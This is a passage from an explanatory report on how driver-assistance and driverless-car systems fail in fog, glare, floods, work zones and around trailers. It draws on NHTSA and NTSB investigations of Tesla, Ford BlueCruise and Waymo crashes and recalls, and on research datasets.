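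The planner chose the right action in 80.14 per cent of 574 scenes from the same family of recordings as its training data, and in 59.72 per cent of a separate set of low-visibility scenes in rain or snow. The average F1 score per scene for identifying relevant objects and conditions also fell, from 88.46 to 68.41 per cent, so the errors began before the planner chose an action.

Weather probably does not explain the whole 20-point drop. The low-visibility scenes came from a private collection that also supplied sets of night driving, complex junctions and dense city traffic. Accuracy on those three sets averaged 69.8 per cent, about halfway between the main test and the low-visibility one. Some of the loss may therefore come from the different roads and recordings, though the other sets were also chosen to be hard. Each set held only 96 to 108 scenes, which leaves a margin of error of about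 10 points either way. The planner also never drove, so nobody knows how many of its wrong choices would have led to a collision.

One part of the experiment bears directly on warnings. A small network, which Yang and colleagues call the Arbiter, looks at each image and decides whether the scene is complex enough to need slower, step-by-step reasoning. It wrongly treated 6.65 per cent of complex scenes as simple in the main test, and 33.76 per cent in low visibility. The researchers suggest that rain and snow can hide small obstacles and blur lane boundaries, which removes the very cues the Arbiter uses. A function that judges visibility from the camera's own images faces a similar problem. (Other ways to flag unfamiliar inputs come under "Detecting an unfamiliar condition while driving".)

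Becker and colleagues' results for rain and snow in daytime dashcam footage suggest that milder weather may do much less harm. ACDC, a public benchmark of about 4,000 road images divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow, is better suited to distinguishing errors caused by poor visibility from those caused by gaps in training data. It pairs each image with a clear-weather view of the same place. Annotators used the clear view to label objects they could not make out in the original image, and they marked those areas as uncertain. A model's errors in areas that people could read unaided are more likely to come from gaps in training data than its errors in the uncertain areas. However, ACDC measures how well a model labels pixels, not how well a car brakes or keeps its lane.

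### The US investigation of Full Self-Driving

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged struck and killed a 71-year-old woman on a motorway in Arizona. She had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash in sun glare, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report on Tesla's later settlement with her family. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, in October 2024, citing reports of this crash and three others in reduced visibility.

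NHTSA had counted nine incidents, with one death and one recorded injury, when it closed that first stage on 18 March 2026. FSD relies only on cameras to observe the road. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

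Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each crash, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The car therefore did not respond to the vehicle, and the driver had no warning that it might not.

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. In its own analysis, Tesla found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

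The nine incidents are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes a separate audit of crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the event. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed, according to NHTSA (2025). Even with a complete count, calculating a rate would require the distance driven with FSD in fog, dust and glare, which is not public.

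### Status of the analysis and Tesla's position

NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the first stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. In the opening document, it extends its concern to the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six more recent incidents to examine. An engineering analysis can provide the basis for a recall, as TTNews notes, but it is not a finding that a defect exists.

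NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, put 24 requests to Tesla. Several would help to separate the possible causes:

- For two versions of the software that judges visibility, the regulator wants the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples showing fog, glare or airborne dust. It also wants the thresholds and the counts of correct and false detections.
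- It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards.
- It asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.
- It requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

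The letter also asks whether Tesla's public statements match what FSD can do. One statement was that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". The trade publication Electrek (2026) interprets these requests as an attempt to document the gap between Tesla's marketing and the system's abilities. The gap matters for safety because a driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over when fog appears.

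Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and false braking. The answers on training data and the softened alert were still due on 12 August. The investigation was still under way in early December, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). This is a weak source because it is an AI-generated summary on a Chinese news site. There was no public sign of a closure or a recall.

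Tesla's detailed defence is mostly secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argued that releasing the company's answers on reduced visibility would help competitors and let hostile parties smear its brand, and asked for them to be kept confidential permanently. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that a reply from summer 2025 has no public version.

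Tesla says publicly that it has improved its cameras and software, and its website states that FSD requires active supervision. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. Working from the sensor's raw light measurements could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail that the sensor never recorded. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results behind its claim.

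The public evidence supports two explanations, a sensor limit and a failure of the warning function. A shortage of foggy or dusty training images may have contributed to both the failures to detect vehicles and the failures to warn, since the visibility software is also trained on examples. The extent of that contribution can't be determined without Tesla's answers about its datasets and thresholds.

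### Waymo's driverless cars and flooded roads

Waymo, whose cars are driverless, issued a recall over a failure that occurred after a car had detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it judged potentially impossible to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept the car into a creek, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

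The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo says that on higher-speed roads, these vehicles tend to slow but not stop for a flooded lane that may be impassable. The report's section for the cause is blank. A blinded sensor probably wasn't the cause, since the car had identified the danger and had time to slow. The evidence suggests that the car then made the wrong decision, though a poor estimate of the water's depth may have contributed.

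The depth of floodwater is hard to judge from a moving car. The surface reflects the sky and can resemble wet tarmac, and a camera cannot show the road beneath muddy water. Braking for every puddle would make a car unusable in rain, so its planning software needs a limit on how much uncertainty to accept. Waymo's system accepted too much uncertainty on a road where the consequences were severe. More flood recordings might improve depth estimates, but developers could already require the car to stop when depth is uncertain.

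On the day of the incident, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. It also suspended all service in San Antonio, as Traffic Technology Today reported. The company told TTNews that it was working on more software safeguards.

In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. No such report appears to have become public by early December. The temporary measure works for a company that can withdraw its whole fleet before a storm. A carmaker selling driver assistance can restrict the feature, but the owner can still drive into the storm, and the driver has to decide whether to stop at the water.

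### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Musk defends Tesla's use of cameras alone by arguing that conflicting data from several types of sensor confuse the system and create more risk than a single type does, according to 试驾备忘录. Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then abandoned it, saying it added more noise than useful signal. False alarms are a real concern, which also led Ford to make its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

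How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines its output with the first sensor's. Suppose that in clear weather a camera misses 10 per cent of vehicles and a radar independently misses 5 per cent, and that in fog the camera misses 60 per cent while the radar still misses 5 per cent.

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Missed in clear weather | Missed in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 10% | 60% |
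| Either sensor is enough | 0.5% | 3% |
| Both sensors must agree | 14.5% | 62% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why having a radar is weak evidence that a car can cope with fog. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect a vehicle, the radar's detections are no use once fog obscures the camera's view. If it brakes when either sensor detects one, it misses few vehicles but brakes for every false alarm from either sensor. A sensible design would give the radar more weight as the camera's view deteriorates, which again requires the system to recognise the deterioration.

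Radar also cannot fully replace the camera. With an angular resolution of two degrees, it can locate an object 100 m away only to within about 3.5 m, roughly the width of a motorway lane, so it may detect a vehicle in fog without establishing which lane it is in. It also does not detect painted lines. Lidar locates objects much more precisely, but fog degrades both lidar and cameras.

Some evidence suggests that people at Tesla saw value in radar. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports second-hand that engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It also reports that Musk wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, while maintaining that no good enough radar existed. The contents of the document titled "Radar Saves Us" are not public, so although the title sounds like an admission, it does not show how radar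 performed in tests.

The best evidence would come from testing the same car and software in fog, dust and glare with the radar on and off. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any comparisons between versions and for its validation work before and after the 2021 change. There is good reason from physics to expect that radar would help a car detect vehicles in fog or dust, but until such results appear, nobody outside Tesla can say how many of the nine crashes it would have prevented. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes involved cars with radar, and Waymo's driverless car combined cameras, radar and lidar when it drove into the flood.

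Slowing down helps regardless of which sensors a car has. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla changed how FSD controls speed in bad weather with version 15 in November 2026, but the public evidence for the change so far is an owner's account of driving in fog, which Musk endorsed. Judging whether the change is enough requires measuring how far away the system can reliably detect a vehicle in each kind of weather. "Measuring where a system stops working" covers that measurement.

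## Work zones: when the road contradicts its markings and maps

A car can follow the wrong line, cone or sign in a work zone even when its camera detects all of them. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of path planning through roadworks, cites federal figures of 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022, 742 of them drivers and passengers.

### Which cue each part of the car follows

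Road crews do not always remove a road's old markings when they add cones and temporary signs. Human drivers learn that the cones and temporary signs override the paint, and that a police officer overrides both. A driver-assistance system may not rank cues this way, because its separate functions respond to separate cues. The table shows this for the Ford Mustang Mach-E, using the NTSB's description of the car.

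| Cue | Function that uses it | How roadworks can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Painted lines | Lane centring, which needs visible lines on both sides | Old lines may remain beside new ones |
| Stored map | Permission for hands-free driving; speed limit | The map may be older than the roadworks |
| Speed-limit signs | Intelligent cruise control, if the driver has switched it on | The sign and the map may disagree |
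| Vehicles ahead | Cruise control, collision warning, emergency braking | Barriers and signs can resemble stopped vehicles |
| Cones and closure signs | None that the NTSB describes | A closed lane can still look open |

When a motorway's right-hand lane closes ahead, Ford's BlueCruise does not respond to the first warning sign. If a temporary sign then lowers the speed limit, ordinary adaptive cruise control keeps to the speed the driver set. Ford also offers Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which takes the limit from the stored map and from signs the camera reads, and uses the camera's reading if the two differ. Drivers can set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit, and BlueCruise works without it.

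Next, a slanting row of cones, called a taper, closes the lane. Under a common US rule, the taper's length in feet is the lane's width in feet times the speed in mph, or 660 feet for a 12-foot lane at 55 mph. A car 6 feet wide in the middle of that lane has 3 feet of clearance on each side. If lane centring keeps following the old paint, the car reaches the cones within 165 feet, or about two seconds. BlueCruise usually leaves hands-free mode when a lane closes or narrows, but two seconds gives a driver who has been looking elsewhere very little time to react.

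Crews often repaint lane markings for long projects, and lane centring can then work normally. But the map may still show the old speed limit or an exit ramp that the crew has closed. A route through that ramp leads the car to the closure, and a sign may be the only visible indication that the ramp is closed.

Software that uses cones has to work out which ones belong together. Sahu and colleagues describe a method that draws an outline around each group of cones. It can enclose the rows on both sides of an open lane in a single outline, which makes the road appear blocked. They also describe their earlier system, which switches between following the map, the painted lane and the edge of the work zone. Such a system is easy to inspect, but it fails if it misidentifies the situation.

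### The Philadelphia crash

The second of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the stationary Elantra at 72.4 mph. Neither the Mach-E's driver nor the system braked. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died.

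The road was part of a multiyear reconstruction project. Crews had shifted the lanes to the right, narrowed them from 12 feet to 11 and lowered the speed limit from 55 mph, though nobody was working there that night. None of these changes took the road outside BlueCruise's operating domain. The NTSB found that the narrower lanes still met Ford's requirements and that the painted lines were clearly visible. A lower speed limit affects BlueCruise only if Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is on.

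The first warning sign stood 6,317 feet before the crash site, and signs showing 45 mph followed at four places. Data the car sent to Ford show that hands-free mode started 86 seconds before the crash, at 78 mph. At the car's speed, the first sign was about a minute from the crash site, so BlueCruise was apparently steering when the car passed every sign. Ford had the most recent map data available, which still listed the limit as 55 mph.

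The car did not record whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was on or what speed limit it had detected. The NTSB infers that it was off, because it would have allowed at most 65 mph (the 45 mph limit plus the 20 mph tolerance). This assumes that the camera had read the 45 mph signs. If the camera had missed them, the map's outdated limit would have allowed up to 75 mph, and the function could have been on. The NTSB's inference is more likely correct, since the signs were plain to see. Either way, nothing in the car held it anywhere near 45 mph. The NTSB lists both the driver's speeding and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

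The driver was in no condition to compensate for this. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and states that cannabis may have worsened the impairment. Two seconds before impact, the driver-facing camera captured her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel, but the car's monitoring system had classified her as watching the road. Investigators later had another driver look at a phone held in the same position in a Mach-E, and the system consistently made the same mistake.

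### What the Ford's sensors detected

The Ford recorded what its camera and radar together detected in its lane during the last two seconds. The distances to the Elantra in this table were calculated from the car's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle registered ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | 64 to 57 m | A moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
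| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | 51 to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 to 0.2 seconds | 13 to 6 m | A stationary vehicle, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the Elantra. Emergency braking requires a confidence of 5, so the stationary detection could not trigger it. Collision warning has no such threshold, but the software requested a warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react. Because the camera alone never detected a threat, the NTSB concluded that the late detection most likely came from the radar.

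These data suggest that Ford's 65 mph rule, under which cruise control ignores stationary vehicles to avoid false braking, made little difference in the Philadelphia crash. The sensors detected nothing stationary until 0.4 seconds before impact, and even full emergency braking from that moment would have lowered the impact speed only from 72 mph to about 66. The trade-off behind the rule is harder in work zones, where stopped vehicles are more likely, but so are barriers, signs and parked machinery that a radar could confuse with them.

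Speed made a bigger difference. If the car had been doing 45 mph and had detected the Elantra at the recorded distance of 15 m, full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 31 mph. The NTSB is more optimistic, concluding that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the severity of the crash. It bases this on tests in which the Mach-E did well with a stopped vehicle at speeds up to about 50 mph. Those tests do not show how early the sensors would have detected the Elantra in the dark and on a curve.

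An attentive driver would have had a better chance than the software. The road allowed a view of at least 524 feet, a distance that takes about 5 seconds to cover at 71 mph and nearly 8 seconds at 45 mph. The Genesis blocked that view for part of the time, but the NTSB could not determine for how long.

The camera may have failed to register the Elantra because of a sensor limit, a gap in the training data or a cautious detection threshold. In the image saved one second before impact, investigators could make out the car about 100 feet away, even at a resolution of 120 by 160 pixels. By then, at least, the problem was probably in the software that interprets the image rather than in the sensor. The public evidence does not show whether that software was trained on too few stopped cars at night or required too much certainty to register one. Ford said it would not expect this generation of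 camera and radar systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in such conditions.

In the San Antonio crash a week earlier, the same model with the same software hit a stationary Honda where there were no roadworks. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of 1,300 feet and a 70 mph limit. Conflicting road cues are therefore not needed to explain why BlueCruise failed to respond to a stopped vehicle. The Philadelphia work zone added a reduced speed limit that the car did not enforce. The NTSB counts it as a deficiency that Ford allows hands-free driving in work zones with reduced limits, and notes that BlueCruise neither reduced its speed tolerance there nor monitored the driver more strictly. (Its recommendations come under "Restricting use to tested conditions and reporting failures".)

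### Waymo's driverless cars and closed lanes

Waymo's driverless cars have made a different mistake in work zones by driving into the closed area. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix passed a ramp-closure sign and entered a motorway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. Road authorities had planned these closures, so better closure data might have kept the cars away even if they could not read the signs. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

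The improvements did not stop cars from entering work zones in a second way. On 18 May seven driverless cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane beside them and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles that had its fifth-generation driving system and could make driverless motorway trips.

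In the first version of the recall report, which Waymo sent to NHTSA on 17 June, the company described the remedy only in outline. The version of 2 July gives more detail:

- The software recognises motorway work zones better and gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
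- Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures and to give remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one.

Waymo began returning to motorways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. On 5 November, the date given in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, places the closure near Burlingame and reports that on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another driverless Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them.

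California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. The restriction applies to the company's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department said the cars kept entering active construction zones despite Waymo's corrective measures, and called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, Paoletto reports.

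The company then stopped motorway trips everywhere, although the order covers only California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas that had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that safety problems had already halted Waymo's motorway rides in California once that year. At the end of November, Carscoops (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported two further recalls, one of which still had no fix. It is too early to treat either recall as the remedy for the November incursions. By early December, there was no public sign that California had lifted its restriction.

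The four dated groups of incidents involved 16 driverless cars. That is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the number of work zones that Waymo's cars passed correctly is not public. Five cars made the same error on one day and seven on another, presumably because they all ran similar software. After one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but identical software can repeat the error until someone intervenes. Driver-assistance systems share this weakness, though each car has its own driver who may notice the error.

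### Failing to recognise a work zone, or failing to give it priority

In the recall report, Waymo says the driverless cars may have entered the work zones because they failed to recognise them, because they put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. The two problems need different repairs.

A simplified planner shows how each error can produce the same manoeuvre. Suppose the software assigns a probability *p* that the lane beyond the cones is closed. Entering a closed lane carries a penalty *C*, and staying in the present lane carries a penalty *H* because of another hazard, such as a lorry merging too closely. The car crosses the line of cones if *p* × *C* is less than *H*. These quantities are invented for illustration.

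| Case | *p* | *C* | *p* × *C* | *H* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 30 | Stays out |
| Poor recognition | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Enters |
| Wrong priority | 0.95 | 25 | 24 | 30 | Enters |
| Poor recognition, higher penalty | 0.20 | 200 | 40 | 30 | Stays out |

More training images of closures could correct the poor recognition by raising *p*, but not the wrong priority, because in that case the software already detects that the lane is closed and enters anyway. Correcting the priority requires changing the penalty or the training signal that produced it.

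A higher penalty can also make up for weak recognition, as the last row shows. Waymo's remedy is similar in that the car now slows down when it only *may* be in a work zone. The drawback is unnecessary caution. Raising the penalty from 100 to 200 lowers the value of *p* at which the car stays out from 0.30 to 0.15. A few cones left behind after a job might then be enough to keep it in a lane where the other hazard is real.

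Waymo's records presumably show whether the software had labelled the area as a work zone before the car crossed the cones, but the recall report does not include them, and its section on the cause is blank. The report's wording supports a recognition failure for the driverless cars in Phoenix, but is consistent with either a recognition failure or a priority failure for the seven cars in May. The San Antonio case, in which a driverless car entered floodwater, was closer to a priority failure because the car had detected the danger and slowed down first.

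BlueCruise in Philadelphia does not fit either description. It read lane lines, vehicles and perhaps speed signs, but Ford had not designed it to change its behaviour in a work zone. Better recognition of cones would have made no difference unless some function used the result. Recognition is also not sufficient for a system that plans its own route through the cones, as Ghosh and colleagues found when simulated planners did badly despite receiving the positions of other vehicles directly. (Simulation built from work-zone videos comes under "Whether adding rare cases to the training data closes the gap".)

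### How well networks recognise work zones

Public driving datasets offer little material for training a network on roadworks. A comparison by Sahu and colleagues lists three classes of work-zone object in nuScenes and none in BDD100K. Anurag Ghosh and colleagues published the ROADWork dataset in 2025 to fill this gap. It has 4,375 videos and 9,650 labelled key frames from more than 5,000 work zones in several cities, and it distinguishes 15 types of object. Ghosh and colleagues warn that both standard perception software and foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of data) can fail in these scenes.

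ROADWork is limited for teaching a car where to drive because most of its labels mark objects, signs and paths in the flat image. Its three-dimensional paths, available for 5,430 images, are reconstructed from video, not measured directly. Sahu and colleagues therefore built a dataset with measured positions for lane edges, work-zone edges and drivable paths. It contains 149,478 images from the driving simulator CARLA and 5,178 from real roads.

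They trained two versions of a network to draw all three kinds of line, one from a camera image alone and one from a camera image and lidar. The training images came from two of CARLA's virtual towns. The researchers tested both versions on other images from those towns and on 11,729 images from four towns not used in training. They counted a line as correct if it lay, on average, within half a metre of the true one.

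| | Familiar towns, camera | Familiar towns, camera and lidar | Unfamiliar towns, camera | Unfamiliar towns, camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, lane edges | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| F1, work-zone edges | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Average error of the chosen path | 0.08 m | 0.08 m | 0.61 m | 0.61 m |

The drop in lane F1 from 0.97 to 0.50 is strong evidence that the network had learned features particular to its training towns, since the simulator and the kinds of cone were the same. Adding lidar did not help. The score of 0.97 is probably too high, because the familiar test images share streets with the training images. The average path error of 0.61 m is also serious, because a car 1.9 m wide would have only about 0.7 m to spare on each side in the 11-foot lanes of the Philadelphia work zone.

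Most of the loss came from lines the network missed. For the lane edges it did find in unfamiliar towns, the average error rose only from 0.08 m to 0.20 m. Sahu and colleagues report a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.52 in those towns. Those two figures give an F1 of about 0.60, so they presumably come from a different way of averaging the results.

The network had drawn some of the missing work-zone edges correctly, but with so little confidence that the software discarded them. In one unfamiliar town, the hardest of the four, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the F1 for work-zone edges from 0.08 to 0.36, with no change to the lines the network predicted. Becker and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect with their person detector.

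This result separates two causes of failure that a driver could not tell apart. Part of the failure came from a threshold chosen in familiar surroundings. The improved score of 0.36 is still poor, so much of the rest came from the network's inability to draw the right lines. The improvement applies to one simulated town, and finding it required labelled images from that town. A carmaker could not count on having such images for roadworks that appeared overnight.

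Even in familiar towns, the network was much worse at finding work-zone edges than lane edges. An earlier version's most common error was labelling a work-zone edge as a lane edge. A planner that treated a row of cones as an ordinary lane line might keep the car on the correct side while it stayed in lane, but then allow a lane change through the cones. Waymo's driverless cars did something similar in May, although no public evidence shows that they made this particular error.

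The results on real roads were better, but the network again scored much lower on work-zone edges than on lanes. Sahu and colleagues retrained it on three real recordings and tested it on a fourth, made at night. With the camera alone, F1 was 0.90 for lanes and 0.51 for work-zone edges. Adding lidar changed these scores to 0.88 and 0.55. The test recording has only 773 images and comes from the same collection as the training recordings, so these results are a weak guide to performance on other roads.

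The researchers also let the network steer through simulated roadworks at up to about 20 mph. A separate lidar controlled the speed and stopped the car for obstacles, even in the version whose network used only the camera. The main score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or other infraction. Over 211 routes, the version whose network also used lidar scored 64.4 and the camera-only version 63.0. SimLingo, a much larger driving model that had not trained on this dataset, scored 59.3. Neither version's lead over SimLingo was statistically significant, and SimLingo completed more routes without fault, 37.4 per cent against 34.3 for the lidar version.

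Weather had a modest effect in these runs. The version with lidar scored 68.0 in clear conditions, 63.7 in fog and 61.6 in a storm at night. Its failures depended heavily on location, and 77 per cent of collisions happened in two of the unfamiliar towns. In typical failures the researchers examined, the car left its route before it touched a cone.

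## Recognising other vehicles' trailers and towed loads

Driver-assistance systems can fail around trailers even on ordinary roads in clear weather. A trailer seen from the side looks little like the back of a car, it pivots at the hitch, and a towed vehicle may face one way while travelling another. The best-documented failures are two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Tesla cars drove under semitrailers crossing the road.

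### Long sides, bends and misleading headings

A driver-assistance camera mostly sees other vehicles from behind, with a lamp on each side and a wheel near each lower corner. On the side of a semitrailer, the lamps and wheels are in different places. A 53-foot trailer standing across the road 20 m away spans about 44 degrees of the view, compared with 5 degrees for the back of a car. Most of that span is a flat panel, with the wheels bunched near one end and a gap underneath. If the panel's lower edge is 1.1 m above the road, a camera 1.3 m up and 50 m away can see more than 200 m of road beyond the trailer through the gap.

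Radar measures speed along its line of sight, and a trailer crossing at right angles has almost no speed in that direction. The software may therefore treat the trailer like the stationary objects that Ford's cruise control ignores at motorway speed.

A detector usually represents a trailer it has found as a rigid box with one position, size and heading. A lorry in a tight turn does not fit this shape. Suppose a 14 m trailer and a 6 m tractor, each 2.5 m wide, meet at a right angle. One box around both measures about 14 m by 6 m, and roughly half of it is empty road. The box's single heading is also wrong for at least one of the two units.

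Datasets label vehicles towing trailers in different ways. *The Interstate-24 3D Dataset* (2023), made for tracking motorway traffic, uses one box for a car and its trailer because the two behave as a "single semi-rigid body". That works well on a straight motorway. nuScenes has a separate class for trailers, so a detector can box the vehicle and trailer separately, but other software then has to determine that they are joined.

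Software also needs the angle at the hitch to predict where the towing vehicle and its trailer will go. According to *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations* (2026), this angle directly affects a lorry's manoeuvrability, stability and collision risk. Many of the methods it reviews need extra sensors or markers on the trailer, which a passing car cannot assume are there.

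### The crashes at Williston and Delray Beach

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes the first crash, near Williston. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the second, in Delray Beach. In both crashes, a lorry driver failed to give way to a Tesla running Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the Tesla's driver died.

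| | Williston, 7 May 2016 | Delray Beach, 1 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Conditions | Afternoon, clear and dry | Before dawn, clear and dry |
| Car's speed (limit) | 74 mph (65 mph) | 69 mph (55 mph) |
| Lorry's movement | Turning left across the car's lanes | Crossing the car's lanes at about 11 mph |
| Point of impact | Right side of the trailer, about 45 feet behind the front of the lorry | Left side, just behind the trailer's midpoint |
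| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |

Before the Williston crash, the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The car's cruise control registered no vehicle ahead in the last 95 seconds, and the NTSB found no record that the system had identified the lorry as a moving or stationary object. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated. Glare is an unlikely explanation, because the sun was high and behind the car.

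NHTSA (2017) explained why the car had not responded when it closed its own investigation. The camera's processor classified vehicles using a large dataset of images taken from behind, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. Emergency braking required both sensors to agree. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object the camera had failed to classify, but only if both sensors had detected it.

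The Williston crash is therefore unusually good evidence of a gap in training data, although rarity did not cause the gap. The developers wanted to prevent rear-end collisions, so they chose training images for that purpose. Collecting more driving data would not have helped if they had kept only the views from behind. The rest of the industry had the same limit. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was designed for crossing traffic. Neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target in track tests, and NHTSA found no defect.

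The sensor evidence from Delray Beach is more ambiguous. Tesla told the NTSB that the camera software "did not consistently detect and track" the lorry, which suggests that it did so some of the time. No camera detection matched the radar data. Tesla also said that its warning and braking functions were not designed for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. Those limits alone could explain why the car did not brake. The public evidence does not show whether more side views in the training data would have made the camera's tracking steadier.

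Earlier recognition would have let the car slow sharply before reaching the lorry. The lorry was moving at 11 mph, and its front crossed the car's path about 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was some 80 m away. If the brakes had responded within half a second and slowed the car at 7 m/s², it would have reached the lorry's path at about 15 mph instead of 69, when only the rear end of the trailer was still in the way.

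Neither driver made up for what the system missed. At Williston, the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active. At Delray Beach, the driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the speed the car was travelling, the first hands-off warning would have come after about 25 seconds. The NTSB attributes both crashes to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it blames on overreliance on the automation. It lists Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design allowed drivers to disengage from driving.

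### What has changed since 2019

Four months after the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel and began locking out drivers who ignored repeated warnings. Those changes did not prevent the Delray Beach crash. When Tesla later removed radar, the system no longer needed camera and radar to agree, but it also lost any help the radar could give. Full Self-Driving now handles junctions, where crossing traffic is routine, so its developers almost certainly trained it on more than the backs of vehicles.

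In 2020 the NTSB noted that manufacturers designed and tested warning and braking systems for vehicles travelling along the same path. Since 2023 the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP has included a target crossing from the side, but that target is a car, with no high, open gap beneath it. The two Florida crashes are now mainly evidence about older designs. No public test appears to have measured how current driver-assistance systems respond at motorway speed to a semitrailer standing across the road.

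### The pickup that Waymo's driverless cars hit twice

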